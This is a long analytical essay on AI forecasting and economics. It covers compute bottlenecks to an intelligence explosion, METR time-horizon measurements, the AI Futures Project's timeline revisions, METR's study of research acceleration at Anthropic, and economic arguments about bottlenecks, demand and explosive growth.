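AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million machine researchers may not have enough computing to test their ideas if the supply of computers stays the same. This is the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data in a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the computing that goes into a full run. A company that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can train a model with twice the effective computing, but its experiments have to double in size too. It can still run only 100 of them with the computing that one full run uses, however many researchers it has.

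Eth and Davidson reply that experiments do not have to get bigger. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, each doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many tests on the same machines. Their best evidence is that OpenAI, before training GPT-4, accurately predicted some of its properties from models that had used less than a thousandth as much computing. Machine researchers could also find bugs before a test starts, stop a test as soon as the answer is clear, and work on improvements that need little computing, such as better tools and prompts.

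The GPT-4 example is weaker support than it seems, because OpenAI was predicting how a known design would behave at a larger scale, which is a different task from finding a better design. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the transformer brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when they train with little. Researchers limited to small experiments could have underrated it.

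Rising computing power also distorts the estimates of r. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing available to AI researchers grew very quickly, together with their numbers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, or from ideas that work only at large scale. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers than in the historical estimates. Eth and Davidson allow for this by cutting their estimate from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. The same halving would reduce Chan and colleagues' estimate from 1.39 to about 0.7, which means a fizzle. An r above 1 on fixed hardware would therefore require a smaller cut, or large enough unmeasured gains from better tools and new abilities to make up for it.

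Two other inputs, training text and human researchers, could run short. Internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, so models will have to learn more from their own attempts. That works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and AI research has many such checks. Human researchers could run short if some research tasks resist automation. A model by Davidson and others, which includes hardware as well as software, reaches infinity despite such tasks if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

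Companies are adding chips rapidly and are unlikely to stop. More chips allow more experiments, which makes acceleration more likely than calculations with fixed hardware suggest. But factories and budgets limit how fast companies can add chips, so each cycle of a feedback loop that depends on new chips takes a long time.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. To estimate r properly, economists need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing to run machine researchers. Only the companies have those figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

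## Forecasts from measured AI abilities in 2025 and 2026

The research equation needs a separate forecast of when AI will take over all the research. Forecasters used to estimate such dates by comparing computers with brains. Since 2025 many have extrapolated from AI test results instead, because they can check those results against each new model, while nobody has been able to check an estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary test scores are hard to extrapolate, however, because AI models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and the harder test that follows has a different scale.

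### How METR measures a time horizon

In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, created a common scale for AI models by ranking tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 small software development tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. This let METR plot GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

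METR gives an AI all the tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a person would need, so an AI with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

An AI's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for an AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. If so, the two figures imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, and that the model would complete about 96% of one-minute tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. The 50% horizon suits a company whose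 staff check everything the AI does, while the 80% horizon is more relevant to leaving an AI to work alone.

METR's original trend, which covered six years, had a doubling time of seven months. The team behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted a faster trend, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's newest models matched that prediction. By 2026 the usual estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was about four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated 3.5 months and found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, had also become about twice as fast in early 2024.

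The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the lower range at 50% success around 2024, so some of the growth then probably took less improvement than it seemed to. Fithian's curve is close to a straight line outside that range, so this problem does not affect later growth.

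### From a time horizon to a date

The best-known forecast to use time horizons is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the contributor suggested treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

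The group's AI Futures Model, which followed around the start of 2026, turns the trend into probabilities for three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

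The model uses time horizons only for the first milestone, to estimate how much effective training compute an Automated Coder needs. It then simulates how automated coding speeds up research. The main ability still missing at that stage is research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing which experiments to run.

A simplified calculation with the date formula shows how much the forecast depends on the doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes three years and puts the Automated Coder in early 2029. At seven months per doubling, it arrives in 2031. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, nine doublings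 take only about two years, and the date is early 2028.

There is a reason to expect doubling times to shorten. An AI that could do human work of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. The time horizon would then become infinite at a finite date (a finite-time singularity), although the AI itself would have ordinary, finite abilities. Nobody knows when the curve should start to bend, and the forecast date can shift by years depending on when it does.

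### The revisions of April and August 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead forecast earlier dates than before. Newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend, and METR had issued a new version of its test with a steeper curve. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

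| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over nine doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by more than a year. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months. Together these changes are enough to explain Kokotajlo's whole shift, but only the shorter doubling time came from data on the trend. The lower requirement came from a new opinion about the threshold, which is as hard to check as the brain estimates were.

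The group said as much in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That gives

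5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

or May 2028.

The weak point of Kokotajlo's calculation is its starting value. METR timed developers with and without AI and found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) considers this result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average uplift of 4, which is probably too high. The calculation gives spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with a starting value of 4.

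The three methods produced similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The dates agree partly because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland and his co-authors also changed the model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a training run, which makes very fast growth less likely.

They also judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, up from 65% in the spring. Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Someone replied there that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

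### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up research within a leading company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

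METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part when it began in late 2025.

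There is little public evidence for the 80%. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since Claude learned to write code on its own for hours around the time the scores began to climb faster. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those estimates little weight because they came from informal polls and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

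METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help other developers go faster, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff also disagreed about the size of the speedup, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

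Outsiders can still test the published figure, which varies with the method and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of method, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs. Ord also gets about 1.4, using a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, which can look like a lasting change of slope when a line is fitted to the data.

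Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more doubts that METR itself raised. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it contains tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said its figure might be too low because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. It saw no sign that computing, data or ideas would run short within 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study.

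Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the case that Anthropic had not redacted. He is right, and METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement to favour 2 over 1.4. Some acceleration is well supported, but its size and the share due to AI are much less certain.

The size of the speed-up also mattered for Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at two years of progress in one. In August the company had reported a speed-up of less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. Days later, Anthropic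 stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates to 2027

Five days after METR's study, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors now also give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

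The starting estimate was that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give a similar result if 80% of a doubling is measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The estimate covers all progress, so it implies a larger effect than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from growth in computing, which did not speed up. Software would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. Doubling researchers' output may not double the speed of software progress, because they also need computers for their experiments.

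Lifland and colleagues used six methods to get from there to a date:

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising amount of uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
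| Tom Davidson's simple model of software feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods are cautious in that they leave out any further acceleration from automation. Davidson's model instead assumes that software feedback accelerates by itself, the condition that the theory of r describes. The estimate from staff reports gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the reports are too optimistic, and correcting for that would push the date later still.

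The third method relies on the strong assumption that AI will keep taking over research work at a steady rate. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. A straight line through those points reaches 100% in late 2027. But companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter may take much longer than the first. It could also go faster if the AI that does the first three quarters helps to automate the rest.

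The last row deserves the least confidence. Lifland and colleagues admit that less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They got February 2027 by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, so the date comes from the fastest few per cent of simulations in a model whose forecast had just failed.

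An observation to which a model assigns a very low probability should usually reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone gave equal odds to this model and to a rival that put the chance of such a speed-up at 30%. After seeing the speed-up, they should give this model only about a 12% probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and tried changing the parameters and structure, but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its forecast dates moved later because AI's contribution then appeared to grow more slowly.

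Alternatively, the model may have been right and METR's estimate too high. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is correct and AI accounts for 80% of it on the same logarithmic scale, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3. That is the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would not be very surprising. Greenblatt, however, accepted METR's higher figure, said he had been seriously wrong, and called the study a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

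The six methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent. Most use Anthropic's scores, surveys or automation data, so an error in those would shift several dates together.

### Task data from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, have published how often their AI succeeds at the work their own researchers give it. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares these data with the forecasts. The AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

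Naam estimated METR-style horizons for current models from their ECI scores, using the rule that each five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. The results were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. On a trend that doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies.

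Part of the gap comes from the definition of task length. METR records how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are about 3.3 and 4.1. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar estimate, with horizons on randomly chosen company tasks a half to a third as long as those on METR's tests. Unlike Naam, Redwood Research did not see that gap growing quickly. Ten is an upper estimate, though, so the remaining gap is probably larger than three.

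Naam's evidence of a trend comes from OpenAI alone, and the slow growth from June to October covers only a short period. In September OpenAI published monthly figures from January to July for how often its AI completed tasks of each length. Google followed with a similar chart, but for only one period. In November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

These numbers are consistent with METR's study. An assistant that fails one time in five on a 16-minute task can still speed up a researcher who checks its work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. METR's study also covered a different company. Naam's evidence counts against the next step, in which AI runs the research alone. For a SAR, a company has to trust AI with projects that last months.

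According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out only a faster rise in training compute, but companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The spending and AI explanations may overlap, because an economist would count the money Anthropic spends on running Claude as a researcher as an input, while METR would count it as a contribution from AI. If spending caused most of the acceleration, the acceleration will last only as long as investors keep paying for it.

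Company revenue, the other new input to the AI Futures Model, also has to be interpreted carefully. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster.

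### Why the dates lie decades apart

The three people who built the AI Futures Model work from the same data, but their dates for the slow cases lie decades apart. These were their August forecasts for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
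| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates differ by five months, the medians by about two years and the late dates by forty years. The three forecasts largely agree on what happens if the trend holds, but disagree on what happens if it breaks, because the date then depends on how long it takes to find a missing idea, and test scores provide no information about that. Someone who reads every chart as Lifland does but thinks a break is more likely than not can have a median decades later than his.

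Forecasters disagree partly about whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that requires judgement. Redwood Research estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tests. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential trend continued, but that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test takes much the same research taste that a SAR needs. Forecasters who expect this skill to follow coding within a year or so arrive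 at 2027 or 2028, but those who think it needs a new training method have no trend to extend.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the fast trend will last. *METR Time Horizons* gives only three possibilities: the tests could reach their ceiling without producing human-level AI, the pace could slow in 2026 or 2027, or human-level AI could arrive in the late 2020s. The pace has not slowed so far, and on Anthropic's index it has increased, which makes a slowdown less likely than before. The tests could still reach their ceiling before human-level AI arrives.

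Even people who took METR's study very seriously disagree about the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that progress has accelerated but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

OpenAI's figures could soon narrow the range. Naam's estimate of its 80% horizon for autumn 2026 is 16 minutes. If that horizon doubles every four months, as METR's does, it will pass two hours by autumn 2027. If it is still under an hour by then, a SAR in 2027 will look very unlikely, whatever the benchmark scores are.

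## Economic limits: bottlenecks, demand and productivity

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher concern the work of a few companies. Economists ask whether the whole economy would also grow faster, and they define the singularity by a growth rate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) sets the threshold at output growth of more than 20% a year, which would double output in under four years. Rich economies now grow by about 2% a year.

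### Why one slow step can hold back the rest

Suppose a job takes ten hours, its steps cannot substitute for one another, and AI can do nine hours of the work instantly. A worker can now finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, but no more, because each job still needs an hour of human work. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the work and people move to what is left, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

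Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to whole economies, where growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when farms and factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper and spending shifts to services that have hardly changed. The economist John Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, gives the example of a haircut, which takes as long as it did a century ago.

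The limit is less strict if the parts of the work can partly replace one another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions. Below one, an input that gets cheaper takes a falling share of spending, and above one it takes a rising share. For many equally important tasks with an elasticity σ below one, the limit becomes (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ):

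| Share of work that AI does instantly | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0 | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The tenfold limit is therefore the strictest case, and nobody has measured σ well for the tasks that AI might take over. But the values in both columns stay finite until the last task is automated.

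The economist Charles Jones argues that because software makes up about 2% of US output, an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer if everything else stayed the same. This is a good reason to doubt that cheaper code alone would transform the economy. However, the argument assumes that software keeps doing the same things, and AI developers are trying to expand what software can do.

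Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to estimate how quickly machines take over tasks. Automation accounts for about half of past US growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). For any given task, machine productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so productivity on a task grows faster once a machine takes it over.

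Their simulations of the future vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports from an early draft that AI raises output by 4% by 2040, adding about 0.3 points a year to growth, and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, all machines improve at the pace of Moore's law and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

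The weak-link model does not by itself give a slow forecast. The slow results also assume a pace of automation based on US history since the 1950s, which AI developers dispute. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. People still have to decide which calculation a computer should do and which hypothesis to test. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back any number of machine researchers.

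### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in US economic statistics. He started from a model with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). In his example, the labour force is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, producers use more and more information capital in place of labour, until information capital accounts for nearly all the value of production. It is then the main input in producing more information capital. Each unit produces 10% more every year, so reinvesting a constant share of output enlarges the stock by a growing percentage. Growth rises sharply after about 70 years, although the rate of innovation never changes.

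With an elasticity below one, the same 10% improvement ends in stagnation. Capital's share of income falls towards zero, and output per person stops growing. The whole forecast therefore depends on one number, which Nordhaus could not measure precisely enough. He looked instead for other changes that the economy would show on the way to a singularity:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
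|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital stock growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
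| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A slow rise, mostly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus's last test addresses a common objection from Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss much of the improvement in digital technology. If they did, industries that buy computers would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. He found no such general pattern up to 2014.

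Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) quotes the 2021 journal version, in which he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and offers the tests as an early warning.

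Capital's share of income has kept rising at about the same pace. Labour's share of income in US nonfarm businesses was a little under 54% in late 2025, the lowest since 1947, which leaves about 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s.

The tests would detect, decades in advance, a singularity in which computers gradually replace labour. They could not detect one driven by a feedback loop that starts only when AI takes over AI research, because such a loop would not have affected the statistics for 1948 to 2015. The tests also cover only one country, which earns income from technology used worldwide.

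In a forum discussion of the study, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant used the study to adjust Roodman's forecast. He argued that periods of fast and slow change tend to last, so some forty years of relative stagnation should delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years, from Roodman's 2047 to between 2067 and 2087. Another participant pointed out that Nordhaus's model is not obviously more trustworthy than Roodman's, since it relies on more theory and Roodman's allows for chance.

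### What happens to spending when computing becomes cheap

In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin had asked a similar question about buyers. He accepted that computers might become a thousand times better in twenty years and described two possible results. People might use them for much the same things as before, at almost no cost. Computing would then add less and less to growth, because making an almost free good even cheaper saves hardly any money. Or digital methods might replace older ones in one industry after another, and each industry would start to improve as fast as computers. He thought this had happened in communications around 1990, when progress went from 4 or 5% a year to about 70%.

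As computing gets cheaper, the share of income spent on it depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose buyers spend 2% of their income on computing and its price falls a thousandfold. If the elasticity is 1.2, they buy about 4,000 times as much and the share rises to 8%. If it is 0.8, they buy only about 250 times as much and the share falls to 0.5%. If it is exactly one, the share stays at 2%. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because the economy carries on as before only at that value. In 2005 he estimated that the actual elasticity was slightly above one.

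He also suggested why it might stay near one. Many problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal step in accuracy takes several times as much computing as the last. An exponential fall in the price of computing then produces only linear progress. In a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Riley Harris describes similar evidence that exponential gains in hardware have produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding.

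The elasticity is hard to measure. When Quiggin reposted his review in 2012, the economist J. W. Mason pointed out a flaw in the data, which count improvements in quality as lower prices and higher sales. If a million people buy a $1,000 computer in each of two years, and statisticians judge the second year's model to be 10% better, they record a price fall of about 10% and a 10% rise in sales. This gives an elasticity of about one, although nobody bought more computers or spent more money. Between 2001 and 2011 the official quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133%, while their value in dollars rose by 3%.

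Nordhaus also tested demand, using 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six groups of information goods and services, such as telephones and internet access, gained share, which fits Quiggin's estimate for computing. Even strong demand cannot produce a finite-time singularity by itself, because if consumers spent all their money on the fastest-improving goods, the economy would grow only as fast as those goods improve.

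Trillions of investors' dollars now depend on the answer. On 19 October 2026 Quiggin republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI, like fusion power, twenty years away. Six weeks later he republished it with a new introduction as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He writes there that if the elasticity is too low, AI will transform fields such as programming and mathematics but not most others, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He considers this outcome slightly more plausible, citing a chart of flat spending on AI tokens, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

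Recent revenue growth suggests, however, that people are not using computing only for the same things as before. Genewein and colleagues cite an average 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given AI ability, so users have to buy 13 times as much each year to keep spending level. Yet the revenue of the leading AI companies grew several-fold in 2025 and faster in early 2026. This growth does not settle how strongly demand responds to price, because customers were paying for new abilities as well as cheaper old ones.

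### Growth when machines can do every task

The bottom row of the table of limits gives the main argument for explosive growth. Nordhaus illustrates it with aircraft. Output per pilot doubles when a crew shrinks from two to one, and becomes infinite when it shrinks from one to zero, as in a drone. He thinks this would distinguish a singularity from steam power or electricity, which multiplied human work without replacing human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues add that each task that still needs people becomes a bottleneck, which raises the pressure to automate it next.

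In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, examined whether AI could make economic growth about ten times as fast as it is today. They gave three reasons why it might. A company can build more AI workers whenever it has the money, which it can't do with people. The number of AI workers could therefore grow very quickly. Automating many tasks within a few years would also raise output by a large amount over that period.

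The last reason holds even if some weak links remain. Suppose AI does 90% of all work and the strict tenfold limit applies. If the change takes thirty years, output grows by 8% a year, and if it takes ten, by 26%. Growth falls back once output reaches the limit, so this would be a boom rather than a singularity.

Under full automation, growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, because workers multiply along with machines and each doubling of output allows twice as much research. Bloom and his co-authors' figures for the whole US economy imply that returns to research, r, are about a third. That is far below the threshold of 1 for software on a fixed stock of chips, but the threshold doesn't apply here because chips and factories multiply too. Each doubling of output then improves technology by about 25%, so the next doubling takes 20% less time. If the first takes a year,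 as Binder estimated for an economy with the right machines, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years.

Inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, could stop the acceleration. In the same equations, growth accelerates only if the share of income going to these inputs stays below r, or about a third. Their share is now much smaller, but if they are weak links, it will rise as everything else becomes cheap, and the acceleration will end. The disagreement therefore shifts from human labour to materials, energy and land, where there is less evidence.

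Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments to explosive growth from AI and judged that most were probably not decisive. They left open how strictly governments will regulate AI, how severe physical bottlenecks will be, how much superhuman abilities are worth, and how fast automation will proceed. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. In the comments on Harris's summary, one supporter argued that growth could reach ten times today's rate even if AI left some tasks to people. A critic answered that a jump to 10% a year is faster growth but not accelerating growth. The distinction is fair, though growth at that rate would still double the economy every seven years.

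*GATE* (2025), a model by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, simulates these ideas and lets anyone adjust the assumptions online. It assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective training compute. Spending on chips and research increases that compute, with diminishing returns and extra costs for spending too fast. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (their elasticity of substitution is below one), so the least productive tasks limit output. A planner who can foresee the results chooses how much of the world's output to invest.

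In Epoch AI's main scenario, growth passes 20% a year when AI has taken over only about 30% of tasks. The weak-link table gives a twofold gain for 30% automation at σ = 0.5, so growth that fast requires AI to take over those tasks within about four years. The planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than a fifth of world output. The largest US technology companies invested about $400 billion, roughly one-sixtieth as much.

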